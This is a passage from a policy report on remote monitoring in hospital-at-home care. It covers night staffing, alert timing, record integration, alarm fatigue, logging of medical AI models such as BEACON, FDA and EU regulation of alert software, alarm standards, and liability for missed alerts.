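A nurse who covers a large area may also misjudge what patients say on the phone. One Dutch manager said that patients in Groningen who report "not feeling well" could be near collapse, while people in Amsterdam would go straight to hospital.

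### Nights, and the journey to the home

*Hospital at home worldwide*, a survey of programmes in many countries, found that 88.3% operated seven days a week, but a seven-day service may still close at night. The virtual ward in *Beyond the Bedside* took up to 30 patients and was open from 8 am to 8 pm, although its wearable sensors also recorded overnight. If alarms occurred at the same rate as the Boston machine-learning alarms, 30 patients would set off about 12 while the service was closed, two of them useful. Nobody would see these alarms until morning unless another team watched the dashboard.

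Services close at night largely because of cost. The head of one Dutch centre said that even 2,000 patients would not be enough to justify an evening or night shift. Hospitals make similar choices. In *A Retrospective Observational Study of Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, the central monitoring station had staff only during weekday day shifts, and the researchers expected that round-the-clock staffing would have led to faster responses.

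Several hospitals could share a night desk. The Dutch staff warned that specialists find it harder to trust nurses from another hospital, and that a patient's readings might go to a cardiologist who does not treat that patient. For an acutely ill patient, these drawbacks are probably smaller than the risk of having nobody on duty.

CMS requires American programmes to be able to get emergency staff to the home within 30 minutes, but the patient may already have waited some time before a nurse decides to send them. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation falls to 88% at 3.00. With the Copenhagen filter, the alert fires at 3.10. In Houston, data could take up to 20 minutes to synchronise fully, and a similar delay here would mean the nurse received the alert at 3.30. If the nurse then spends five minutes checking the record and making two unanswered calls, and the crew takes the full 30 minutes,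 help arrives at 4.05, which is within the CMS limit but 65 minutes after the patient's saturation fell.

*Practice standards for acute hospital care at home* (2025) presents the first national standards for American programmes. A council of the Hospital at Home Users Group, an association of programmes, drew up 31 standards covering areas such as leadership, training, staffing, safety and clinical protocols. Programmes then scored themselves on each standard, with −1 for not meeting it, 0 for meeting it and +1 for exceeding it. Their totals averaged 9.75 and ranged from −5 to 31, the maximum.

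Only 49 of 213 programmes replied, and those doing well may have been more willing to reply. The researchers conclude that the vast majority of programmes met or exceeded the standards by their own assessment, but this is weak evidence of how they perform at night. The group has since revised the standards, and the October 2025 version has 32, according to the John A. Hartford Foundation's *JAGS Paper* (2025). A programme could learn more from an unannounced drill, in which a volunteer's sensor sends a low reading at 3 am and somebody times the phone call and the crew's arrival.

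### Getting readings into the right record

Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards organisation, publishes formats that let health systems exchange data. Its Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) standard divides health information into small units called resources. An oxygen reading becomes an "Observation", which can hold the type of measurement, the value, the unit and the time, with links to a "Patient" and a "Device". If the monitoring platform and the hospital's record use FHIR in the same way, the reading can enter the record without anyone retyping it. The Digital Medicine Society's *technical operational considerations* recommend FHIR and other HL7 standards for care at home. They refer readers to a case study of a commercial product, which is not independent evidence that linking systems in this way improves care.

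A reading in the correct format can still end up in the wrong patient's record. For *Health Care Providers’ Experiences and Perceptions With Telehealth Tools*, Low, Ko and Ang (2025) interviewed 20 staff of a hospital-at-home programme in Singapore. One doctor said staff had to enter patient details into the monitoring system because they did not transfer automatically from the medical record, and any mistake carried forward. In Houston, nurses matched patches to patients by barcode, but poor contrast on the labels sometimes made the barcodes hard to scan. Staff scanned the packaging instead until the manufacturer improved the barcodes.

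Sensor mix-ups could be harder to notice at home. A couple might both have sensors, or a returned kit might still be linked to its previous user. If two patients' sensors are swapped, the team may send help to the wrong person while the record of the patient who needs it shows normal readings. The nurse who sets up the kit can reduce this risk by taking the patient's pulse by hand and checking that a matching value appears in the right record.

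The service also has to decide which readings to file. A sensor that takes one reading a minute produces 1,440 values a day for each vital sign, far too many for a doctor to read. Houston staff documented median values, which some distrusted at first. A median summarizes stable readings well but can hide a short emergency. If a patient's oxygen saturation is 95% for most of a four-hour period but 84% for 20 minutes, the median is still 95%. The record should also keep the individual readings around each alert.

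The health record needs to include the rule that fired, who took the alert and when, what they found, what they decided and who will follow it up, because even a complete set of readings does not show whether anyone responded. FHIR has separate resources for tasks and communications, so a system can store these steps in a form that other software can read. The review of falls monitoring found that documenting technicians' interactions was good for quality of care but cumbersome. Software can fill in the times and readings, so the nurse has to add only the finding and the decision.

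### When alerts are on a separate screen

Castonguay, Paré and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec*, interviewed 19 home-care nurses and 11 managers in a pilot for older people with heart failure. These patients were less acutely ill than hospital-at-home patients. The alerts appeared on a supplier's dashboard that was not connected to the existing clinical systems, so nurses had to switch between systems, enter information more than once and reconcile data that did not always match.

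About 16 of the 21 nurses in the pilot opened the dashboard daily or almost daily. Each nurse followed only one to five patients on it, and some of those with a single patient relied on colleagues to handle the alerts. That can work if everyone knows who is responsible, but an alert doesn't help if nobody opens the dashboard.

Nurses reported alert fatigue even with so few patients, especially when they covered for colleagues and received alerts about people they did not know. One admitted to doing "the bare minimum". A nurse who knows that a patient's weight always rises after a family dinner can judge an alert in seconds, but a nurse who doesn't know the patient has to read the notes first. Hospital-at-home teams are likely to have the same problem, because the night nurse may never have met the patient.

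In the interviews, one nurse described noticing symptoms of worsening heart failure in a daily report, and the patient received a diuretic before getting any worse. Another nurse found that a patient's oxygen was falling at night and told the doctor, but nothing happened. The project did not formally track alert volumes or response times, so it is unclear which outcome was more typical. The project also created work that would not appear in hospital studies. One nurse often had to drive to a home with poor reception to restart a watch or tablet.

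Clinicians outside the monitoring team may not know that the monitoring screen exists. A Dutch nurse said that if a heart patient contacted the surgery department, the surgeon would have no idea that the patient was being monitored. The coroner in the Suzanne Eccles case warned of a similar gap between a virtual ward and an emergency department. A hospital could start to reduce this risk without full data exchange by adding a banner to the main record with the words "monitored at home" and the monitoring team's phone number.

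None of these studies measured response times before and after a service connected its alerts to the health record. Houston staff estimated that the programme saved about four hours per nursing shift, but they attributed this to fewer manual checks, and the estimate was not based on timed work. The case for integration therefore rests mainly on the problems staff describe when alerts and records are not connected. Those descriptions are plausible and consistent across countries, but they do not show how much time a connection would save or how many errors it would prevent.

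### Alarm fatigue and the freedom to override

For *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, Barry, Purdue and colleagues (2026) spent three days in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit, which treats patients after heart and lung surgery. All 14 nurses, doctors and other clinicians they interviewed mentioned alarm fatigue. One nurse estimated that 85% of alarms were false but felt ethically obliged to check every one. The unit already had a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but staff rarely used it. They thought it performed no better than their own judgement, partly because heart failure after surgery can look like sepsis.

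Researchers asked staff how certain a prediction should be before it triggers an alert, and the answers ranged from about 75% to nearly 100%. A 75% cut-off makes sense only if a needless alert does three times as much harm as a missed event, which is unreasonable for a patient who is about to deteriorate. The staff probably assumed that other monitors or the bedside nurse would catch most of what the AI missed.

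A hospital-at-home patient who is alone at night has no such backup, so the 75% cut-off should not apply there. It would also rule out every alarm in the Boston comparison, where the highest positive predictive value was 25%.

Nurses still filter alerts for doctors when monitoring moves to the home. In the cardiothoracic unit, nurses often checked the data before a doctor heard about a problem. Mosch, Sümer and colleagues (2024), in *Alarm Management in Intensive Care*, found the same pattern during 102 hours of observation in a German unit, where doctors relied on nurses to tell them about critical situations. The unit had no established standards for managing alarms, so staff improvised, which they considered a problem. Remote nurses have fewer ways to check an alert. For example, brushing one's teeth can look like a dangerous heart rhythm on a monitor, and a remote nurse, unlike one in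 intensive care, can't see the toothbrush and has to ask.

For *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul and gave them five scenarios, including one with misleading but persuasive AI advice. The nurses considered AI advice useful only if they could question, verify, delay or override it. Several said they would be held responsible if they followed bad advice. Thirty-five of the 38 had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care, so their answers are better evidence of their professional principles than of how they would behave with a real system at the end of a long shift.

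These principles suit home intensive care, where the nurse can look at the patient's chest before deciding that an alert is wrong, and can keep watching the patient during a ten-minute delay in acting. They are harder to apply remotely, where the nurse sees only the numbers, which may be old. Software for remote nurses could allow a delay but immediately request a new measurement and repeat the alert if none arrives. It could also prompt the nurse for a reason for each override, as long as giving one takes a single tap.

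### What a useful log holds

A health record documents what happened to the patient. To find out why an alert fired, or why none did, a hospital also needs a log of what the software did. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a standard that creates a record each time a medical AI model runs. The table lists the record's nine fields with an invented example from hospital-at-home.

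| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | Record number; model ran at 3.10 with data retrieved at 3.09 |
| Model | Deterioration model, version 2.3 |
| User | Automatic run every ten minutes |
| Target | The patient's identifier |
| Inputs | Oxygen 88% at 3.08; last blood test 41 hours ago |
| Artifacts | The model's uncertainty and the readings that mattered most |
| Outputs | "High risk", as shown to the nurse |
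| Outcomes | Phone call at 3.14; paramedic visit at 3.50 |
| Feedback | Nurse's comment: "Breathless on the phone, alert correct" |

The record begins when the model starts, so it includes runs that fail. That would help a service notice some silent faults. But a sensor that stops sending data may never trigger a run, so a log for home monitoring should also list readings that were due but did not arrive.

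Noori and colleagues tested MedLog for about three months in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. The unit used BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff had reported frequent alarms just after patients arrived, and the team confirmed this in the logs of 212 admissions, where 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. This pattern was similar for patients who later developed organ failure and those who remained stable. The team then stopped sending doctors BEACON alerts during the first hour after admission.

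The log also showed a more dangerous problem that nobody at the bedside had noticed. BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 when the last laboratory measurement was less than two hours old to 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The score fell even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. Because doctors order tests when they are worried, the model had apparently learned to associate recent tests with higher risk, and it gave patients without a recent test lower scores. Earlier evaluations on stored data had found only a minor effect because the researchers had left out periods in which key measurements were missing.

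This finding is especially relevant to the home, where blood tests may be days apart. A model with the same flaw could rate almost every home patient as low risk. A developer who moves a hospital model into the home should check how its scores change as each kind of data gets older. The screen should also show the age of the data next to the score.

BEACON may also have changed the data it relied on. Doctors ordered a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation, in 74% of the four-hour periods after a circulatory alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. The alarm may have prompted the test, or doctors may have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarm. If alarms prompt tests, and a recent test raises the risk score, one alarm could make the next more likely.

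In the Bern logs, BEACON's AUC for respiratory failure was 0.97 in patients under 50 but 0.82 in those aged 65 or over. Many hospital-at-home patients are in the older group, so an overall accuracy figure can mislead a home service.

### Checking the alerts that nobody sees

If the Bern rule held back an important warning, the doctors might never find out. The hospital should therefore keep logging suppressed alerts and count how many patients developed organ failure before the first alert that got through. The share of early alarms was similar in patients with and without later organ failure, which suggests that these alarms gave doctors little useful information. Suppressing them could still harm the occasional patient who deteriorates within the first hour.

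Bern's rule also depends on conditions in intensive care, where, as Noori and colleagues point out, doctors are already watching a new patient closely. In hospital-at-home, the visiting nurse may set up the sensors and leave within the hour, so a fixed one-hour pause could leave the patient with neither a nurse nor alerts. A safer rule would hold back mild alerts only while the nurse is in the house.

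In home intensive care, urgent alarms should stay on while the nurse changes the tracheostomy tube, even though the nurse is already at the bed. Nurses in the German study by Lipprandt and colleagues named tube changes among the tasks during which critical incidents happened most often.

Dismissed alerts need the same check. MedLog's pilot in Ho Chi Minh City followed 15 hospital patients with tetanus who wore sensors. For one patient, the researchers compared 33 alerts with the later course of the disease. Clinicians had confirmed eight of them at the time. Another five, which they had dismissed or were unsure about, came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. One patient cannot show how often this happens, but nobody could have discovered it without the log.

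Reviewing a small sample of suppressed alerts is not enough. Suppose a service suppresses 20 alerts a day and a nurse reviews two of them at random. After 30 days the nurse has reviewed 60 and found none that were important. About 5% of suppressed alerts, or one a day, could still be important.

It would be better to have software compare every suppressed alert with later ambulance calls, transfers and deaths. That would still miss patients who deteriorated and recovered at home. To find them, the service could send the nurse a random tenth of the alerts it would otherwise suppress, without saying which ones they are, and record how often the nurse changes the patient's care. In this example, that would add two alerts a day.

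## What regulators require of alert software

A hospital can choose to log suppressed alerts and check what happened to those patients. Whether a vendor must show that its software works before selling it depends mainly on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If it doesn't, a hospital can buy software whose sensitivity and alert burden no regulator has examined.

### The four American criteria

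In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. It is non-binding guidance, which the agency issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a small correction on 29 January. Software for clinicians falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

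1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-type tests, or patterns or signals from a sensor system. A pattern means repeated measurements, such as an ECG trace or the readings of a continuous glucose monitor. Separate vital signs from clinical visits generally do not count as a pattern.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information of the kind clinicians use in care, such as symptoms, a laboratory result or a published guideline.
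3. It supports a health care professional with recommendations but does not direct or replace that person's judgement. A list of options is acceptable, while a specific diagnosis or instruction is not. Licensed practical nurses count as professionals, as doctors do.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA recommends that developers describe the inputs, the algorithm and the validation studies in plain language, and that the software point out missing or corrupted data.

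Under an exception added in the January version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This covers some software that produces a single risk score, which the 2022 version treated as a device. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that such software still fails the third criterion, so the FDA can later decide to enforce the requirements without a change in the law.

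### Why urgent alerts remain devices

The FDA defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because no prompt appeared. The second error is particularly dangerous in hospital-at-home because the dashboard may be the remote nurse's only source of information about a patient at night.

According to the FDA, automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. The agency therefore holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, even if the developer explains it well. The guidance cites only a 2004 aerospace conference paper for the effect of urgency, but the reasoning is also plausible for a night nurse, who will not read about the training data with two minutes to act.

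The examples in the FDA guidance strongly suggest that continuous monitoring software is a device. They include software that analyses hourly oxygen saturation and heart rate to warn a professional of deterioration, and software that uses daily readings from a wearable to predict hospital admission for heart failure. The FDA counts the heart failure software as a device because it gives a specific output and supports a time-critical decision, not because the readings form a pattern. But software that uses a COPD patient's average daily steps to list follow-up options, such as an office visit or a scan, can fall outside the definition.

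The meaning of "time-critical" is less clear. The guidance treats a prediction of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device function. At FDA's March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official added that a warning about harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the fourth criterion. Gonzalez and Newberger complain that developers do not know which time frame is long enough. This makes no difference for most hospital-at-home software, because a model that uses data from a chest patch or wristband already fails the first criterion. The time frame matters for models that use only visit readings and nurses' notes.

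### Three products

The table shows how the criteria apply to three invented products. The dashboard shows a nurse the vital signs from two daily visits and follow-up options from a guideline. The alarm uses data from a chest patch to alert a nurse when a patient is deteriorating. The app gives a relative instructions when a ventilated patient's breathing changes.

| | Dashboard of spot readings | Continuous deterioration alarm | App for a relative |
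|---|---|---|---|
| No images, patterns or signals | Met | Not met | Met only if the relative types in what they see |
| Uses medical information | Met | Not met | Met on the same condition |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met | Not met, because it gives a specific output | Not met, because the user is a relative |
| Basis open to independent review | Met if the decision is not urgent and the basis is clear | Not met, because there is too little time | Not met if the advice is urgent |
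| Result | Not a device | Device | Device |

A dashboard that only displayed the readings would not need to meet the four criteria, because the Cures Act excludes display software separately. Adding a calculation can make the software a device. Software that works out a NEWS total and alerts a nurse when it is high enough for urgent review is probably a device, although the nurse could do the same sum on paper. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous readings but gives no example of a patient who enters four readings a day in an app.

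Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, such as the relative's app, explicitly meets the definition of a device. The FDA does not review every such device before sale, because other policies waive review for some low-risk functions. A reminder to order new tubing might qualify, but advice on a blocked airway is not low-risk. In home intensive care, the same system may advise a nurse at night and the patient's wife by day, and the wife's version is a device even if the nurse's is not.

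Families can also buy products that the FDA has not reviewed. Gonzalez and Newberger describe a second policy change of 6 January, under which a wearable that estimates oxygen saturation can count as a general wellness product if the company sells it only for wellness. The wearable may suggest that the user see a professional but may not call the reading abnormal. If a relative uses such a wearable to monitor someone on a ventilator, its maker did not have to test it for that purpose.

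The same criteria apply to language models as to other software. An official at the town hall said that a language model could meet the fourth criterion if it let the professional review the basis for its recommendations. A tool that summarised visit notes and linked every sentence to its source might meet it. Sentinel, which sorts home readings into levels that include "emergency", almost certainly would not, because its output concerns urgent decisions.

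Monitoring software regulated as a medical device typically reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The company does not have to prove that the product helps patients, so FDA clearance is not evidence that patients do better with these alerts than without them.

### European device classes

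The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if it monitors vital signs, such as oxygen saturation, whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. An independent "notified body" has to assess products in class IIa and above before they are sold. Software that only stores or transmits readings is not a medical device under the regulation.

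Unlike the American criteria, these classes do not depend on whether the user is a professional. An app that monitors a ventilated patient's breathing would be in the same class whether its alerts went to a nurse or a relative.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs outside assessment. Most machine-learning alarms for acutely ill patients will meet that test. The Act probably does not apply to plain threshold alarms, because it is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. If so, the Boston threshold alarms would be exempt from duties that apply to the more accurate machine-learning alarm.

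The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, defines safety components to include any system whose failure would endanger health. It excludes purely non-safety functions, such as those that only make a service more efficient. A filter that can hold back a real alert is clearly a safety component under this definition, even though a supplier might argue that it merely improves efficiency.

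### The date for medical devices

The AI Act's high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus sets this date for products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and medical devices remain on that list. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, the date is 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, to take effect three days later.

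The previous date for devices was 2 August 2027, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* states. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade body, wrongly gives 2 August 2026, which was the old date for Annex III. Taylor Wessing also describes a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of Annex I, where most of the AI Act would not apply to them directly. Lawmakers rejected this change for medical devices but adopted it for machinery.

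Some monitoring software could fall under the earlier date, because Annex III includes AI for triaging emergency patients and AI for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. An employer that used AI to rate nurses by their response times to alerts could therefore have duties under the high-risk rules from December 2027, whether or not the alert software is also high-risk.

A system that is on the market before the high-risk duties apply to it has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. A company could therefore launch an alarm in July 2028 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the duties. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

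### Oversight, logs and the duties of hospitals

The AI Act separates the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it professionally. A hospital or home-care agency is typically a deployer, but a wife who looks after her husband is not. The law also applies to providers outside the EU that sell there, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

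Providers must build human oversight into high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise automation bias, override its output and stop it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A night nurse who needs a manager's approval to silence a faulty alarm would not have that authority.

The FDA uses automation bias to decide which software needs regulation, while the EU AI Act requires providers and deployers to help staff resist it. Training may help with wrong advice, but it protects poorly against a missing alert because the nurse sees nothing to question.

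High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a fault like the one in the Philips service, which stayed hidden for two years. A hospital should keep its logs for several years, subject to privacy law.

Deployers must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and tell the provider about risks. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must also inform workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace, which would give home nurses some notice of what a bedside monitor records.

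Providers and deployers of any AI system already have to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the Omnibus no longer requires them to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. The European Commission can limit AI Act duties that device law already covers at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones, so developers may not know their exact duties until a year before they apply.

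### Standards for alarms and home equipment

Device laws set general goals, and technical standards supply much of the detail. The international alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, bases an alarm's priority on how bad the harm could be and how soon it could happen if nobody responds. The timing of harm counts as "immediate" when people usually have too little time to correct the problem by hand, and "prompt" when they usually have enough.

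| Possible harm | Immediate | Prompt | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or irreversible injury | High | High | Medium |
| Reversible injury | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor injury or discomfort | Medium | Low | Low, or no alarm |

A disconnected tube in a patient who cannot breathe unaided is a high priority, while mucus that could block the airway hours later would be a medium priority. Each priority has its own pattern of sounds and lights, so a carer can hear the difference from another room.

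The table doesn't account for how likely an alarm is to be right. That works for a pressure sensor that detects a disconnection directly, but a prediction model might issue a warning when the probability of a deadly event is 5%. If every such warning gets high priority because the possible harm is death, the family will hear many urgent alarms for events that don't happen.

The standard also covers systems that send alarms to another location. A system that cannot confirm delivery must carry a warning not to rely on it for receiving alarms. One example is a system that texts a relative, whose phone may be silent or out of range.

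IEC 60601-1-11 covers medical electrical equipment used in the home. Manufacturers must design for lay users, who may have had little training, and allow for unreliable mains power and a wider range of temperatures than in a hospital. ISO 80601-2-72 adds requirements for home ventilators whose users depend on them to stay alive. A lay person must be able to operate these ventilators, which need alarms for dangers such as disconnection, blockage or loss of power. Separate standards cover ventilators for people who could manage for a time without them.

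These standards were written mainly for physical equipment. An alert app on a family's own phone may not meet any of them, even if the patient's ventilator meets all three.

### Changing a model after approval

A model may need retraining when patients, sensors or treatments change. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, companies have been able to avoid this by getting a "predetermined change control plan" approved in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test them and what harm they could do. The AI Act similarly requires no new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

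Suppose a plan lets a company retrain its alarm every three months if the new version catches at least 80% of deteriorations in a test on home patients. If the test data include only ten deteriorations, a version whose true sensitivity had dropped to 70% would still pass 38% of the time. With 100 deteriorations, it would pass about 2% of the time. Since serious events are rare in home care, a regulator should check both the pass mark and the number of deteriorations in the test.

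A hospital can also become the provider under the AI Act, and take on the provider's duties, if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or turns a general language model into a deterioration alarm. A clinician who adjusts an oxygen limit within the range in the instructions is only using the device.

The European Union now requires the original provider to help in such cases, for example by sharing technical documents and known ways the system fails. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital should therefore read the language-model company's terms before building on its model.

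### Monitoring and incident reports

In the United States, a manufacturer has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if urgent action is needed to prevent a serious risk to the public. Hospitals and home health care groups have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. Patients and relatives can choose to report problems.

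European manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten for a death and two for a serious threat to public health. They must also collect and review data on their devices for as long as the devices are in use. Under the AI Act, providers will need a plan for monitoring the performance of high-risk systems. The Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for this plan with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Companies will mostly continue to report incidents with AI medical devices through the device system, so that they do not have to report the same injury twice.

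These rules suit faults such as a silent speaker better than they suit missed deteriorations. If a manufacturer states that its alarm catches 80% of deteriorations, it will miss one in five even when the software works as described. A single miss is therefore not a malfunction, and a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% could be detected only by comparing alerts with outcomes across many patients.

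### Transparency in American health records

A separate federal rule covers decision support in health records. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems have had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including its purpose, its training data, how well it performed in tests and how often the developer updates it. A nurse or hospital manager could use these facts to check whether anyone has tested a deterioration model on patients at home.

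The rule applies only to models supplied by companies that make certified record systems. A hospital-at-home service that views alerts on a separate company's dashboard may get none of this information. In December 2025 the federal health IT office proposed removing the requirement as part of a wider cut in certification rules. The requirement stands until a final rule removes it, so hospitals should check its current status and ask for the same information in their contracts with every supplier.

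### Too light or too heavy

Critics who find the rules too light can point out that they are getting lighter. The FDA issued its January revisions without public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They ask whether the agency put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores may endanger patients without proper validation. The day after issuing the revisions, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, though its decision-support guidance still refers developers to the international version of that document. The EU has also given device makers another year.

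Developers can also influence which rules apply by choosing how to state their software's purpose. A company could describe its score as an aid for planning the next visit, even though it knows that nurses check the score at night to decide whom to call. If the FDA accepted that description, it might not enforce its requirements. The agency can ask for usability tests when it doubts that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, but only if it knows about the product.

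The opposite complaint is that regulation keeps useful tools from patients. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the law did not require. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise companies in this industry, agree that the FDA was sometimes too conservative about low-risk software, and they describe the earlier disclosure requirements as almost impossible to meet. In Europe, MedTech Europe objects to parallel duties under device law and the AI Act, and the Omnibus acknowledges that late standards made compliance harder than expected.

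This complaint is strongest for updates. A company might find in 2028 that an alarm it already sells in Europe has BEACON's flaw of giving lower scores when blood tests are old, and fixing it might require a redesign of the model. If that counted as a significant change, the company would have to meet all the AI Act's high-risk duties, whereas the Act would let it go on selling the old version without meeting them. Device law would still require the company to deal with a known danger, but a smaller weakness might stay. Regulators could reduce this problem with a quick review for changes that only correct an error.

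The American relaxation changes little for continuous alarms, which were regulated as devices before January and still are. What the review of these alarms should cover is more important. A regulator could require every manufacturer to publish three figures from patients at home: the share of deteriorations with a timely alert, the number of alerts per patient per day, and the share of time with usable readings. A company that has run its alarm silently in a few home services would already have most of the data.

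## Who is responsible when an alert is wrong or missed

If a patient gets worse and no alert arrives, the family will ask who is responsible. Legal liability determines who has to pay compensation. Professional duty is what a nurse or doctor owes the patient, and a licensing body can enforce it even if nobody was harmed. Moral responsibility concerns who should explain what happened, apologise and put it right.

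The questions of who broke a professional duty, who owes compensation and who should explain a decision can have different answers. A nurse who ignores an alert for an hour may have broken a professional duty, but if the patient was well, there is no injury to compensate. A company can owe compensation for a defect even if its engineers were careful. A manager who gave one nurse too many patients may face no claim, but should still have to explain the decision.

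At least seven parties can affect whether an alert brings help. The manufacturer designs and tests the software. The hospital chooses the product, the patients and the alert limits. A monitoring contractor may run the remote desk, where a clinician decides whom to call. In home intensive care, a home nursing service sends the nurse who sits with the patient. A relative may be the only person who hears the alarm, and the patient may have to put on the sensor.

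### Negligence and the hospital's own duties

Patients who sue clinicians or hospitals usually claim negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent professional would have done in the same situation, and American courts often judge doctors by what others in their field customarily do.

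AI alerts at home are so new that there is little customary practice for courts to consider, so they may look at local protocols and insurers' advice. *Risks Associated with Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*, from the American malpractice insurer COPIC, tells practices to review monitoring data regularly and to have clear protocols for interpreting them. If a service promises patients a call within five minutes, a lawyer will probably cite that promise too.

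A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as unsafe staffing or the lack of a backup. Its own failures matter most when every individual acted reasonably. A hospital is generally less likely to be liable for mistakes by a contractor's staff, so the contract should state who watches the alerts at each hour of the night.

*Failure to Address Cardiac Event Monitor Findings Increases Risk of Death* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) describes a malpractice claim involving a patient who went home after surgery with a heart monitor. The monitor recorded many episodes of a dangerous fast rhythm. The clinic uploaded the findings three weeks later, and the cardiologist did not review them until six weeks later. Staff then left a voice message saying nothing had changed. The patient had a heart attack before the next appointment and died a few days later.

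The monitor had worked, so this was a failure to act on its findings. Causation is less clear, because the patient also had severe narrowing of the heart's arteries, which the monitor was not meant to detect. The article, by a risk manager at the insurer The Doctors Company, recommends signed agreements with monitoring vendors on which "red alert" rhythms they must report for immediate review, and quarterly checks that the arrangement works.

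### American cases and settlements

Other American cases also concern people who did not respond properly to a monitor. *Sudden Cardiac Death Brings $1 Million Settlement*, by Lubin & Meyer, the law firm that represented the family, describes a woman whose portable heart monitor had recorded a life-threatening rhythm. Her doctor let her go home, and her husband found her without a pulse that afternoon. The family claimed that the doctor should have sent her straight to hospital.

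Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Massachusetts General Hospital settled for $850,000 after nurses did not respond to an 89-year-old man's heart alarms. The insurer paid on behalf of the hospital and the doctors and nurses involved. KFF Health News' *Man's Death Triggers Lawsuit Alleging Connecticut Hospital Ran 'Tele-ICU'* describes a family's pending suit, which alleges that the lack of an on-site doctor in an intensive care unit delayed treatment. If the family wins, the case could influence what courts expect of remote staffing elsewhere.

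Some settlements over remote monitoring concern billing rather than missed alerts. McDonald Hopkins' *Remote patient monitoring false claims settlement and fraud alert highlight medical necessity* covers a 2023 federal settlement with BioTelemetry and its subsidiary LifeWatch. The government alleged that they had billed for more expensive heart monitoring than doctors intended, or for monitoring that patients did not need. According to Hall Render's *Remote Patient Monitoring Company Settles $1.29 Million FCA Settlement* (2025), another provider and its physician owner settled allegations of false claims to Medicare. The government can bring such cases without showing that any patient was harmed.

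None of these cases involved software that held back an alert in a patient's home. They also can't show how common such claims are, because many settlements stay private. The parties in the Massachusetts case settled in May 2011 and did not discuss the settlement publicly until November. A family that never learns about a suppressed alert also has no reason to sue over it.

### When the product is at fault

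Product liability depends on whether the product was unsafe, and often applies even if the maker took reasonable care. In the United States it is mainly state law, and courts have not settled whether software alone counts as a product. The maker of a prescribed device usually has to warn the doctor, who must then inform the patient. The fuller FDA approval required for the highest-risk devices blocks many product liability claims, but clearance through the 510(k) procedure generally does not.

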